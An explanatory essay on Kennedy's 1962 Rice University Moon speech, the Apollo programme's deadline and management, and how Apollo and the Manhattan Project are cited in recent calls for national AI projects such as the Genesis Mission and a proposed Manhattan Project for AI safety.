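# Kennedy's 1962 Rice University speech and calls for AI moonshots

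## What Kennedy said at Rice, and why he wanted the Moon landing

On 12 September 1962, President John F. Kennedy spoke at Rice University's football stadium in Houston, Texas, to defend his plan to land an American on the Moon before 1970. NASA's Apollo programme landed its first crew there in July 1969. Politicians, officials and researchers who want large national projects in artificial intelligence now quote the speech because Apollo is the best-known case of a government setting a deadline for a very hard technical goal and meeting it.

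A moonshot is a large project with one ambitious, checkable goal and usually a deadline. The word comes from the Apollo landing, and Rice University's *Reflecting on President Kennedy's 'Moonshot' speech 60 years later* applies it to Kennedy's speech. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people on most intellectual tasks. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. AI safety is the wider work of preventing serious harm from AI, including alignment, testing and security.

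Kennedy asked Congress for the Moon programme on 25 May 1961, sixteen months before he spoke at Rice. In that time, according to NASA's *60 Years Ago*, the agency opened three new centres and chose its method of landing. Kennedy came to Houston on a two-day tour of space sites, to win support for a decision he had already made. His reasons for it go back to the spring of 1961.

### From Sputnik to the promise of May 1961

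The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in 1957, but President Dwight Eisenhower declined to treat this as the start of a race. The political scientist John Logsdon, who wrote the standard history of the Moon decision, recounts in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (1970) that Eisenhower's science advisers estimated that a Moon landing would cost $34 billion to $46 billion, more than the likely scientific return could justify, and that in December 1960 Eisenhower told NASA he would approve no project aimed at one. Kennedy was hardly keener at first. When NASA asked him in late March 1961 to approve its Apollo plans, he put off the decision.

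Then, on 12 April, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Two evenings later, Kennedy asked his advisers in the Cabinet Room where the United States could catch up. He got no clear answer, and his budget director, David Bell, warned that a crash programme to reach the Moon might cost more than $40 billion. Between 17 and 19 April, Fidel Castro's troops defeated CIA-backed Cuban exiles who had landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba.

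It is uncertain how far that defeat pushed Kennedy towards the Moon. Logsdon found that nobody explicitly linked the two at any of the meetings on space. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told Logsdon years later that the Bay of Pigs "put him into a mood to run harder", and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the president might have dawdled after a success in Cuba. The defeat probably hastened a decision that Gagarin's flight had already made likely.

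On 20 April, the day after the invasion collapsed, Kennedy sent his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, a short list of questions. In *Memorandum for Vice President* (Kennedy, 1961), he asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, or a landing with or without a crew, and whether any other space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He next asked about cost, but did not ask what scientists might learn.

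Johnson (1961) replied eight days later in *Evaluation of Space Program* that a lunar landing, by 1966 or 1967, was the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket engineer, had told him that a landing required rockets with about ten times the performance of those the Soviets then had. The Moon was attractive partly because it was so far beyond what either side could do that the Soviet lead in large rockets would matter much less than in any nearer contest.

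Kennedy took the proposal to Congress in May, near the end of a long message on the Cold War. In *Urgent National Needs* (Kennedy, 1961), he first asked for job training, foreign aid, more radio broadcasts to Latin America, new Army helicopters and a programme of fallout shelters. The space section, reprinted in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, opens with the battle "between freedom and tyranny" and the effect of space flights on people around the world who were choosing which side to follow. Kennedy told Congress that no other space project would be "more impressive to mankind", and that it would be better not to go at all than to go halfway.

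### The argument of the Rice speech

Kennedy put the case differently at Rice, where his crowd of about 40,000 included first-year students and schoolchildren who had come by bus. He named the Soviet Union only once in the speech, which Science Focus' *We choose to go to the Moon* prints in full. He referred to the decision "last year" to move the space effort into high gear, and then gave his reasons for it.

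Kennedy began his argument by compressing 50,000 years of human history into fifty years. On that scale, the printing press arrived this year, the steam engine less than two months ago, and penicillin, television and nuclear power last week. He used this quickening pace of invention to support his first premise, that the exploration of space "will go ahead, whether we join in it or not". It is fair evidence that somebody would keep exploring space, but much weaker evidence that somebody else would soon send people to the Moon. Kennedy then added, without argument, that no nation hoping to lead others could stay behind in space.

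Kennedy's second premise concerns who leads in space. He said that space science, like all technology, "has no conscience of its own", so whether it does good or harm depends on people. Few would dispute this, and the comparison with nuclear science supports it. The argument depends more on his next claim, that the United States could help decide between peace and war in space "only if" it held a position of pre-eminence. He gave no argument for this claim. Agreements between rivals might also have helped keep the peace, and a few sentences later he himself called space an opportunity for peaceful cooperation that might never come again. He did not explain how such cooperation fitted with the need for American pre-eminence.

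Kennedy answered the question of why the Moon should be the goal with more questions: why climb the highest mountain, why fly the Atlantic, why does Rice play Texas? He had pencilled the last, a football joke, into his script. He said Americans had chosen to go to the Moon and do unnamed "other things" "not because they are easy, but because they are hard", and that such a goal would "organise and measure the best of our energies and skills". This is a claim about how to run a large effort as well as a call to courage. With one difficult target, thousands of people know what to work on, and everyone can see whether they have succeeded. The claim is plausible, but Kennedy supported it only with analogies that would suit any hard goal equally well. The Moon had been singled out in April 1961 because it was a race the United States could win, and that reason appears in the speech only as a promise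 to win.

Kennedy was more careful about money. The space budget stood at $5.4 billion a year, more than in the previous eight years combined, and he compared it with what Americans spent on cigarettes and cigars. He pointed to better satellites, new companies, tens of thousands of jobs and the growth that Houston could expect. These figures show that the country could afford the programme, but not that it was worth the price. Kennedy admitted that it was "in some measure an act of faith and vision", since nobody yet knew its benefits.

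Kennedy simply declared the date, saying several times that the landing would come before the end of the decade. He could point to the engine test he had watched the day before, but he also told the crowd that the rocket would need metal alloys that nobody had yet invented. He did not explain why the limit should be 1970 rather than 1975.

### What he said in private

Kennedy explained the hurry ten weeks later, in a meeting that he secretly recorded. They met to discuss whether to ask Congress for about $400 million more, which might bring the landing forward by a few months. The press had also reported that NASA was neglecting Apollo. Dwayne A. Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* shows that Kennedy and James Webb, the head of NASA, ended up arguing about what the space programme was for.

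Kennedy asked whether the Moon landing was the agency's top priority. Webb said it was one of several, and that many scientists thought it more important to understand the space environment. Kennedy disagreed, telling Webb that this was "in a sense a race" and that losing it by six months because it lacked priority would be very serious. He said weather satellites and general science could wait. He would gladly spread a purely scientific programme over five or ten years, but the Soviet Union had made the Moon "a test of the system". Unless everyone accepted that, he said, the government should not be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space".

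Kennedy was pressing harder for Apollo than anyone else in the room, though out of context the remark sounds indifferent to it. In a note to the transcript in Literary Hub, Logsdon explains that Kennedy meant mainly the results of space science and was not dismissing the whole space programme. The transcript supports this reading, but it also shows that Kennedy attached a condition to funding the programme. He said in the same passage that the only justification for spending at this pace was the hope of beating the Soviets after starting behind.

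In a less noticed and perhaps more revealing exchange at the same meeting, Webb wanted the goal to be pre-eminence in space generally. Kennedy answered that the government had been claiming pre-eminence for five years and nobody believed it. As an example, he mentioned a $125 million instrument at Stanford that was said to be the best in the world, but he could not remember its name. Someone told him it was the linear accelerator. "That's wonderful," said Kennedy, "but nobody knows anything about it!" He wanted an achievement that people everywhere would notice and understand without help.

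This conversation almost certainly took place on 21 November 1962, the date at the head of the transcript that NASA published. Logsdon and the University of Virginia's Miller Center, which catalogues presidential recordings, give the same date. NASA's *A Historic Meeting at the White House on Human Spaceflight* gives 20 November.

### Second thoughts in 1963

When Kennedy met Webb again on 18 September 1963, he was less sure that the race would sustain political support for the programme, according to excerpts published with the tape of the meeting (JFK Library, 2011). He said space had "lost a lot of its glamour". There would be no spectacular American flight for more than a year, an election was coming, and Webb told him that the landing would not happen while he was president, even if he won a second term. Kennedy asked whether landing a man on the Moon was a good idea, and whether instruments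 could do the same much more cheaply. Webb defended the landing. Kennedy feared that the programme would look like a stunt without a military use, so he wanted to look for one that would let him put "a national security rather than a prestige label" on it.

Two days later, Kennedy proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a joint expedition to the Moon. In his *Address Before the 18th General Assembly of the United Nations* (JFK Library, 1963), he asked why the first flight there should be "a matter of national competition" and complained of the "immense duplications" that a race involved. He also reminded the delegates that UN members had already renounced territorial claims in space, which rather weakens the claim at Rice that only American pre-eminence could keep space peaceful. Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that Soviet Foreign Minister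 Andrei Gromyko called the speech "very good" and "conciliatory".

In a 1964 interview quoted in The Space Review's *Murdering Apollo*, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter Theodore Sorensen said that cost may have played a part in the offer of a joint mission, but that he did not know how large a part. The six excerpts that the library transcribed do not cover a joint mission, so they cannot by themselves show whether cost was a motive.

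The idea of cooperating with the Soviets also predated the money trouble. Garber shows in *Multiple Means to an End* that on 21 May 1961, four days before the address to Congress, Robert Kennedy told a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington that his brother wanted an agreement on space. The president raised a joint Moon flight with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna that June. Khrushchev refused, wavered, and then demanded progress on disarmament first. Sorensen explained the delay by saying that the Americans had little to bargain with in 1961 but had drawn roughly level by 1963. Kennedy denied that he had changed course, writing to Congressman Albert Thomas that the national effort and the readiness to cooperate were "mutually supporting elements of a single policy". He was killed two months after the UN speech, and Johnson pursued the idea less actively.

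The Soviet Union did not commit itself to a race to the Moon while Kennedy was president. Logsdon (2019), in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon*, concludes that the United States "was racing only itself to the Moon" in those years. The two countries were competing in rockets and crewed flight, and by 1963 the Soviets had begun work on a rocket large enough for the journey. But they had not decided to use it for a landing. The CIA had assumed a Soviet lunar programme without hard evidence, and its analysts did not identify the launch site for a very large rocket until spring 1964. Kennedy knew in 1961 that he was deciding without knowledge of Soviet plans, and advisers warned him in 1962 and 1963 how thin the evidence was. He still spoke of a race, which Logsdon thinks was expedient because Apollo would have been much harder to fund without a rival.

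### How historians read his motives

Logsdon calls the Moon decision a rational choice driven by the Cold War. He uses "rational" in the narrow sense that Kennedy had a goal, compared ways of reaching it, and chose the one with the best ratio of benefits to costs. The goal itself rested on disputable judgements. Kennedy believed that his country had to be superior in every aspect of national power, that any Soviet gain in influence was an American loss, and that prestige, a country's standing with others, was a real part of power. Given those beliefs, a spectacular first in space made sense. Kennedy reviewed the program's cost and schedule repeatedly and kept to his choice each time.

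The historian Roger Launius finds this account too "neat and tidy" because people, and especially groups, seldom decide anything on purely rational grounds. He does not dispute the Cold War motive, and in E-International Relations he describes Apollo as an answer to the world's perception that the Soviets led in space and technology. But he doubts that the choice was so orderly, and he has a point. The memo to Johnson listed only space projects, so the survey that followed could hardly recommend anything else. Wiesner recalled years later that there were wider talks, in which Kennedy said he would have preferred something equally dramatic and more useful on Earth, such as taking the salt out of seawater. However, any comparison with projects outside space is much less well documented than the survey of space options.

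Garber, who worked in NASA's history office, finds no solid evidence that Kennedy was a visionary who loved exploration for its own sake, as some enthusiasts have believed, and the 1962 tape is hard to reconcile with that view. The political scientist Vernon van Dyke offered a better explanation in 1964. He argued that the main motive was national pride, by which he meant the country's need for achievement and for the morale that achievement brings. Logsdon accepts that pride mattered but thinks Kennedy valued it chiefly for its effect on other nations. The address to Congress and the remark about the Stanford accelerator both support Logsdon's view. Still, Kennedy had promised to get the country moving again and had then suffered the setbacks of April 1961, so he had reason to want both the morale at home and the effect abroad.

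Walter McDougall raised a different objection in his 1985 history of the space age. He argued that Kennedy was asking Americans to keep their free institutions while accepting far more government mobilisation in the name of progress, and that Apollo carried "technocratic methods" from the military into civilian life. Some of the language of 1961 supports him. Von Braun wrote to Johnson that the United States could not win without measures it had so far thought acceptable only in a national emergency. Logsdon replies that the facts of 1961 to 1963 do not fit the charge, because neither Kennedy nor Webb wanted strong central control and Apollo was funded through the ordinary budget process.

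## How Apollo met its deadline

In a deadline-driven programme, the sponsor fixes the goal and the date first, then adjusts money, methods and other aims to meet them. Most public research instead starts with a budget and sets no date for results. Apollo closely fits the first description. Kennedy's goal was to land a man on the Moon and return him safely to Earth, so anyone with a television could tell whether NASA had succeeded. The date was also public, and almost everything else could change to meet it.

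### A public date and a private one

Kennedy promised a landing by the end of the decade, but NASA worked to an earlier target. Seamans, NASA's general manager from 1960 until January 1968, describes in *Project Apollo* (2005) how the two dates came to differ.

In January 1961, before Kennedy took office, NASA asked a group under the engineer George Low what a Moon landing would require. The group reported a month later that a landing needed no new inventions. It estimated that astronauts could fly around the Moon in 1967 and land in 1968 or 1969 if spacecraft could meet in orbit, or in 1970 or 1971 if one giant rocket had to launch the whole mission.

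Two days after Gagarin's flight, Congressman David King told Seamans that the Soviets were aiming to land on the Moon in 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, and asked whether the United States could match them. Seamans said that the goal "may very well be achievable", then immediately warned Webb that the White House might be unhappy with him. On 2 May Seamans asked William Fleming to lead a study of whether 1967 was feasible. Fleming's group split the work into 1,200 tasks and estimated the time, labour and cost of each. They found that buying land and building facilities would take longest, and concluded in June that NASA could land a crew in 1967 if the money came at once and there were no major catastrophes or labour slowdowns.

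Kennedy had already announced the deadline to Congress in May 1961, more than a year before the Rice speech. His draft had promised a Moon landing in 1967, but NASA administrator James Webb saw it a few days beforehand and telephoned Kennedy's speechwriter, Ted Sorensen. They settled on the end of the decade, which gave NASA about two years more time.

Webb's deputy, Hugh Dryden, later explained to Kennedy why NASA wanted both dates, according to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* from November 1962. NASA had expected Mercury, its first crewed programme, to take 18 to 24 months, but it took 39. Dryden therefore opposed any public commitment to 1967 but still wanted a tight internal schedule to keep up the pressure.

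The expected date moved several times, as the estimates in Seamans's memoir and NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* show.

| When | Whose estimate | Expected first landing |
|---|---|---|
| February 1961 | George Low's group | 1968 to 1971 |
| March 1961 | Seamans, in a budget request | 1970 with more money, 1973 without |
| June 1961 | William Fleming's group | 1967 |
| October 1962 | Brainerd Holmes, head of crewed spaceflight | Second half of 1967 at the earliest |
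| September 1963 | George Mueller, Holmes's successor | Possibly 1971 |
| Before the January 1967 fire | NASA's revised schedule | Late 1968 |
| Actual landing | | 20 July 1969 |

By September 1963, the programme had on paper used up all the slack in its schedule, more than three years before the fire that people usually blame for its delays. NASA recovered by changing its methods.

### Choosing a route to the Moon

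According to NASA, its managers considered three ways to land astronauts on the Moon. One huge rocket could send a ship straight to the surface and back. Smaller rockets could launch that ship in parts for assembly in Earth orbit. Or a main ship could wait in lunar orbit while a small lander took astronauts to the surface and back. This last method, lunar orbit rendezvous, saves weight because the lander does not have to carry the fuel and heat shield for the journey home down to the surface and back up.

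In June 1961, Seamans received a study led by Bruce Lundin. It estimated that lunar orbit rendezvous might halve the weight that had to leave Earth orbit for the Moon, so one advanced Saturn rocket might do a job that would otherwise take two or three. Lundin's group still preferred to assemble the ship in Earth orbit. If two craft failed to meet there, the crew could come home, but nobody could rescue a crew stranded around the Moon.

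A year later, the deadline helped to reverse that preference. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme's spacecraft, direct flight was already losing support because von Braun and others thought its giant rocket, Nova, was too ambitious to build within the decade. Von Braun himself had favoured Earth orbit, but he accepted lunar orbit on 7 June 1962 after more than six hours of argument. *How do we go to the Moon?* reports that he thought its supporters had shown it was feasible, and that further dispute would endanger the president's timetable. NASA announced the choice of lunar orbit on 11 July.

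Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, objected to the risk to the crew. He had Nicholas Golovin examine NASA's plans closely. *Chariots for Apollo* explains that any reversal had to come before NASA awarded the contract for the lander. The objection was serious because nobody had yet brought two spacecraft together in any orbit. But the other routes were dangerous too. Seamans points out that an engine could explode as the crew left the lunar surface, whichever route had brought them there. After some months the White House let NASA go ahead.

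### Webb refuses to hurry

Kennedy had given Apollo the government's highest priority rating on 11 April 1962, according to the Kennedy Library's *James E. Webb's Career*. Holmes later asked Webb for over $400 million extra, privately fearing that the schedule would slip without it. He then asked for permission to take the money from other programmes, including space science. Webb refused both times. Holmes complained to Congress and the press, and told Kennedy directly that more money could speed up Apollo.

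When they met in the Cabinet Room that November, Holmes's charts showed the first landing moving up from October to May 1967 for about $430 million. Webb doubted that the money would save much time, and he distrusted the contractors' eagerness to spend it. McDonnell, which was building the Gemini spacecraft, wanted $25 million a month, and Webb had allowed it $16 million. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Saturn rocket, and NASA had planned for 3,900. Both companies had spare capacity, and Webb did not want NASA to pay to keep it busy. He also feared that Congress might refuse the money after NASA had started to spend it. Seamans added that when a crash programme runs into trouble, untangling the problems can take longer than working at a steadier pace.

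Kennedy had argued hard with Webb about Apollo's priority, but he deferred to him on the schedule. He didn't add money or order NASA to speed up, and Holmes resigned the following June.

Holmes was right that the schedule was slipping, and Mueller confirmed it as soon as he took over from him. But Webb was probably right about the money. NASA's history of the dispute concludes that extra funds, then or later, would probably not have changed the landing date, because the designers of the lunar module, which would carry astronauts to the surface, had technical problems that money could not solve.

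### Fewer tests, more rehearsals

Mueller's remedy was to fly fewer test rockets. Von Braun's engineers were used to testing a rocket one stage at a time, with a live first stage carrying water-filled dummy upper stages. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told them to test the landing rocket, the Saturn V, with all its stages and its spacecraft in place, and to make just two or three flights without a crew. Engineers call this all-up testing. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* explains that water is much denser than liquid hydrogen, so a rocket with water-filled dummies would have been shorter and would have behaved differently in flight from the one the engineers meant to use.

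The first complete Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967. An editorial note to Mueller's memo estimates that all-up testing saved several months or more, while *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* says NASA could not have landed in 1969 without it, because the old approach would have needed at least ten uncrewed flights. The second view fits Mueller's own forecast of 1971 better. NASA made only two uncrewed flights of the Saturn V, and the second was a partial failure.

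Although NASA cut rocket tests, its crews still rehearsed for the Moon on earlier flights. Mercury had shown that one person could work in space. The two-person Gemini flights then gave NASA practice at long missions, spacewalks and bringing two craft together, which lunar orbit rendezvous depended on. Gemini's crews first achieved a rendezvous in December 1965, more than three years after NASA had committed Apollo to it. In NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), the engineer Max Faget recalls that planners had once imagined flying past the Moon, orbiting it and landing on it as successive phases, and that Kennedy's deadline compressed them all into one programme.

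### The fire and the last two years

On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin was filled with pressurised pure oxygen, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely, and its inner hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not force it open in time. NASA redesigned the spacecraft with fewer flammable materials and a hatch that opened quickly outwards, and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen while it was on the pad. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968, 21 months after the fire.

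Jones (2015), in *Success Factors in Human Space Programs*, notes that the board reviewing the fire recommended that NASA put safety ahead of schedule. Most of its members came from NASA, and they kept their information from outsiders, so they had little reason to exaggerate the agency's failings. Their advice suggests that the schedule had counted for too much, but it does not prove that a later deadline would have prevented the fire, as NASA had also used pure oxygen in Mercury and Gemini. Kennedy's promise did at least leave NASA time for repairs. If he had kept 1967 in his speech, NASA would have had to rush them or break the promise.

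The fire set the programme back by more than a year, but it may have delayed the landing by less, since NASA had no lunar module able to land until the summer of 1969. The second stage of the Saturn V was always behind schedule and, according to *Building Saturn*, very nearly made NASA miss the deadline.

The lunar module's delay also led NASA to change its plan for Apollo 8. NASA had planned to test the module with a crew in Earth orbit at the end of 1968. That August, when it was clear that the module would not be ready, Low proposed sending Apollo 8 to the Moon without one. Three astronauts left on 21 December, on the first Saturn V to carry a crew, and orbited the Moon ten times. The flight gave NASA experience of navigation and communication at that distance months before it had a lander to send. But the crew had no second craft to shelter in if their own failed. When an oxygen tank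 exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, its crew survived by sheltering in their lunar module.

NASA tested the lunar module in Earth orbit in March 1969 and in lunar orbit in May. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July, with five months of the decade left.

### What it took

At its peak, Apollo employed about 400,000 people and drew on more than 20,000 firms and universities. Webb always said that managing them was harder than the engineering, and *A Meaning for Apollo* agrees, crediting a system that centralised authority. Webb was not a neutral judge, but engineers made the same point. Owen Morris, who managed the lunar module, remembered communication among tens of thousands of people as probably his biggest challenge. The deadline gave managers a date to measure progress against, and Seamans reproduces charts that NASA used to draw attention to missions falling behind.

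Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, not adjusted for inflation, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. That is about $309 billion in 2025 dollars using NASA's New Start Index, which tracks the cost of aerospace projects. Including Gemini and the robotic Moon probes, the total was $28 billion, or $338 billion adjusted the same way. Using a price index for the whole economy instead, Apollo alone cost about $192 billion in 2025 dollars. At its peak, Apollo took 32 per cent of the federal research and development budget, according to Seamans.

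The early cost estimates were as unreliable as the early dates. Low's group had suggested $7 billion, leaving out Gemini and much of the cost of facilities, and Fleming's had suggested $12 billion. In April 1961 Webb told Congress to expect $20 billion to $40 billion, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, and the final cost fell within that range. But by November 1962 he was assuring Kennedy that it would stay below $20 billion. Apollo met its deadline partly because nobody held it to a fixed budget. The deadline also helped protect its funding, because Webb often warned congressional committees that a small cut would end the country's chance of landing within the decade.

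### After the landing

Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Some of the decline was normal, because a project costs most while engineers are developing and building its hardware. But the government also lost interest in going further. President Richard Nixon cancelled the last three planned missions, and the sixth and final landing took place in December 1972.

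The deadline was partly responsible for this. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, argues that Kennedy picked the hardest goal that seemed achievable in 1961, so anything that followed was an anticlimax. It also attributes the choice of lunar orbit rendezvous largely to the deadline. That choice produced two spacecraft that did their jobs superbly but couldn't be expanded enough to explore the Moon as far as scientists wanted. The Saturn rockets proved too expensive for other missions.

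A slower programme might have left more useful equipment behind, but it might never have reached the Moon. According to the same history, the Vietnam War, poverty and rising deficits were competing for attention by the late 1960s, and could easily have stopped such a programme well short of a landing. This is a strong argument for the deadline, given that Kennedy himself had doubts by 1963. But the deadline gave nobody a reason to continue once NASA had met it. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA stated that Apollo's planned objectives "have been accomplished" and asked for no more money.

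## How the speech and Apollo are used to argue for AI projects

People who call for an AI moonshot use Apollo in three ways. Some use it as rhetoric, to urge a country or company to attempt something hard. Others use it as a measure of scale, asking a government to spend on AI as it once spent on the Moon. Others use it as a template for organising the work, with one goal, one deadline, public money and a single body in charge. Many proposals combine these uses, but most adopt the rhetoric and leave out much of the template.

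### Calls for a national effort

In June 2023, two leaders of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher Rob Reich, described a meeting with President Joe Biden (Stanford HAI, 2023). They wrote that they had told him this was "America's moonshot moment for AI" and that the government should invest in AI as it had in NASA. They complained that industry had produced 32 significant AI breakthroughs the year before, while universities had produced three and government none. They mainly asked for a national research resource that would give academics the computing power they lacked.

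Li and Reich's comparison to Apollo is rhetorical and appeals only loosely to scale, since they named no sum, date or end point. The shared computing resource they wanted was also quite unlike Apollo. NASA directed hundreds of thousands of people towards one landing, whereas a shared resource lets many researchers pursue their own questions.

The American Science Acceleration Project looks more like Apollo because its stated goal has a specific target and a deadline. Led by Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, it aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030, according to the CAIS Action Fund's *Joining the ASAP Coalition*. The fund, an AI safety group, joined in the hope of combining faster discovery with national security. But "ten times faster" is much harder to check than a Moon landing, because the answer would depend on whether one counted discoveries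 or timed the path from an idea to an approved drug.

Heinrich credits the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, with coordinating "AI Moonshot proposals" for the project. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) collects them. One would build a database of a million peptides (short chains of amino acids) to train an AI that finds new antibiotics. Another would automatically repeat published experiments. Seven of the 17 proposals concern security, including one to protect American AI from theft by foreign states and a military-led effort to find hidden malicious behaviour in models. IFP argues that companies have too little commercial reason to do this work quickly, or at all. That is a good argument for public money, but it supports separate projects with their own goals.

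### Apollo or the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, is the usual alternative to Apollo as a model for AI projects. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to develop AGI. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, replied that Apollo would be a better model.

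Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue for an open, civilian programme. They expect AGI to have many uses, unlike a bomb, which has one, so a country would gain most by spreading it through its economy and not just by inventing it. They argue that people adopt only technology they trust, and that a secret military programme would make them suspicious. Such a programme would also draw the United States into a contest to build data centres and power stations, which China builds very quickly.

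The argument about trust is plausible, but its main example is weaker. They point out that nuclear power lost the public's trust despite causing, by their count, only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, and they blame fear of radiation and the technology's association with weapons. But accidents and high construction costs also held nuclear power back, and neither came from wartime secrecy.

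Chessen and Martell take Apollo's openness and civilian control as a template, but not its single goal or its deadline. Their programme would spread AI through society, develop civilian uses, fund neglected research, improve safety and security, build a national store of data, expand energy production and conduct diplomacy with China. Apollo is weak evidence that one programme could do all this. NASA could set other aims aside because it had a single goal, a Moon landing, and the training and new technology that Chessen and Martell admire were largely by-products.

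They also claim that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific endeavour would reduce the risk of conflict with China. The history fits this claim poorly, because Kennedy chose the Moon as a race that the United States could win. Apollo does show that rivals can compete in public and without weapons, and the Soviet Union did not immediately commit to a landing in response.

But the Soviets stood to lose mainly prestige in the race to the Moon. Chessen and Martell call AGI critical to national defence, want the most expensive models protected from theft, and present their plan as a way to achieve American dominance in AI. Chinese officials could reasonably fear such a programme whatever its name. Kennedy's 1963 offer of a joint mission would be a better precedent for avoiding a race, but no joint mission followed. The case for Apollo over the Manhattan Project is therefore stronger on public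 trust at home than on relations with China.

### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump's administration has compared the same AI project to both the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project. On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order starting the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. The White House announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, describes the mission as "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program". The order itself, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), does not mention Apollo. It compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and places it in a "race for global technology dominance". One reason for choosing the Manhattan Project may be institutional, as the order notes that the project laid the foundation for the Department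 of Energy and its national laboratories, which now run Genesis.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called the Genesis Mission the largest marshalling of the government's scientific apparatus "since the Apollo Project" (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*). Officials gave reporters no estimate of its cost (Axios, *Trump orders wide-ranging "Genesis Mission" to boost AI research*), and Trump's order committed no money.

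The department is building a platform that joins its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, for researchers to use on a list of national challenges. The overall aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Like the senators' goal, this goal has a number and a date but no agreed measure. The order also set a nearer target that is easier to check, giving the department 270 days to try to show a first version of the platform working on at least one challenge, if funds allowed.

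By mid-2026 the Department of Energy's list for the Genesis Mission had 26 challenges. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* objected that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26" and urged the department to choose a few with results that Congress and the public could measure. Some of the challenges already fit that description, such as one that aims to double the speed at which companies build nuclear reactors and cut operating costs by more than half. IFP also acknowledged that choosing would be hard because each national laboratory works on different problems and members of Congress defend the laboratories in their own states. The department has since added seven challenges.

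Unlike Apollo, which received large new appropriations, Genesis has relied mostly on existing ones. According to IFP, the department had awarded $320 million for the platform by mid-2026 and had invited bids for another $294 million to work on the challenges. Most of this came from its regular budget. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had warned that some research programmes would probably lose money, and some scientists computing time, to make room for the platform.

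The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum technology office at the department to support Genesis. The House spending bill did not fund the office (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly backed research, but Kratsios acknowledged that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The department announced another $159 million in project awards that October (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

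A year after the order, the Genesis Mission's director, Darío Gil, was still asking Congress for more funding (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He also disputed reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reports that in its first year the Genesis mission started 297 research projects at 369 institutions, secured $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners, and brought its first supercomputer, Lux, into service at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One project aims to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours. This is a lot of activity for one year, but it does not show that American science has become more productive. NASA had not flown an Apollo crew a year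 after Kennedy's address to Congress either, though everyone knew what would count as success. Genesis follows part of the Apollo template because it has a responsible department and a rough date, but the comparison is much weaker as a claim about scale.

### Proposals for AI safety

Proposals for AI safety often cite the Manhattan Project instead of Apollo. The economist Samuel Hammond explained his choice in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Some people concerned about safety wanted to pause research on more powerful models. Hammond answered that the wartime project had aimed to master atomic weapons, not to slow their construction, and he wanted the government to master AI in the same way.

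His project would have five functions:

- bring the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree safety rules
- build secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks
- compel the companies to work together on safety, and to train and test risky models in those centres
- let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models
- give the government computing facilities to train models for its own use

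Here the comparison serves as a real template, with public money, officials in charge and powers to compel companies, but without a defined end point or completion date. Hammond also used the Manhattan Project to indicate scale. He put its cost at $24 billion in today's money, compared with at most $200 million to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and thought several billion dollars would be enough to start.

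The most disputable part of Hammond's plan is how he would spend the money. He wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could then afford, including some that might be dangerous, so that researchers could study them years early. He accepted that this might produce a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions. If the controls failed, a project meant to reduce the danger would have made it arrive sooner, and the Manhattan Project offers no reassurance on this point because it did produce the weapon.

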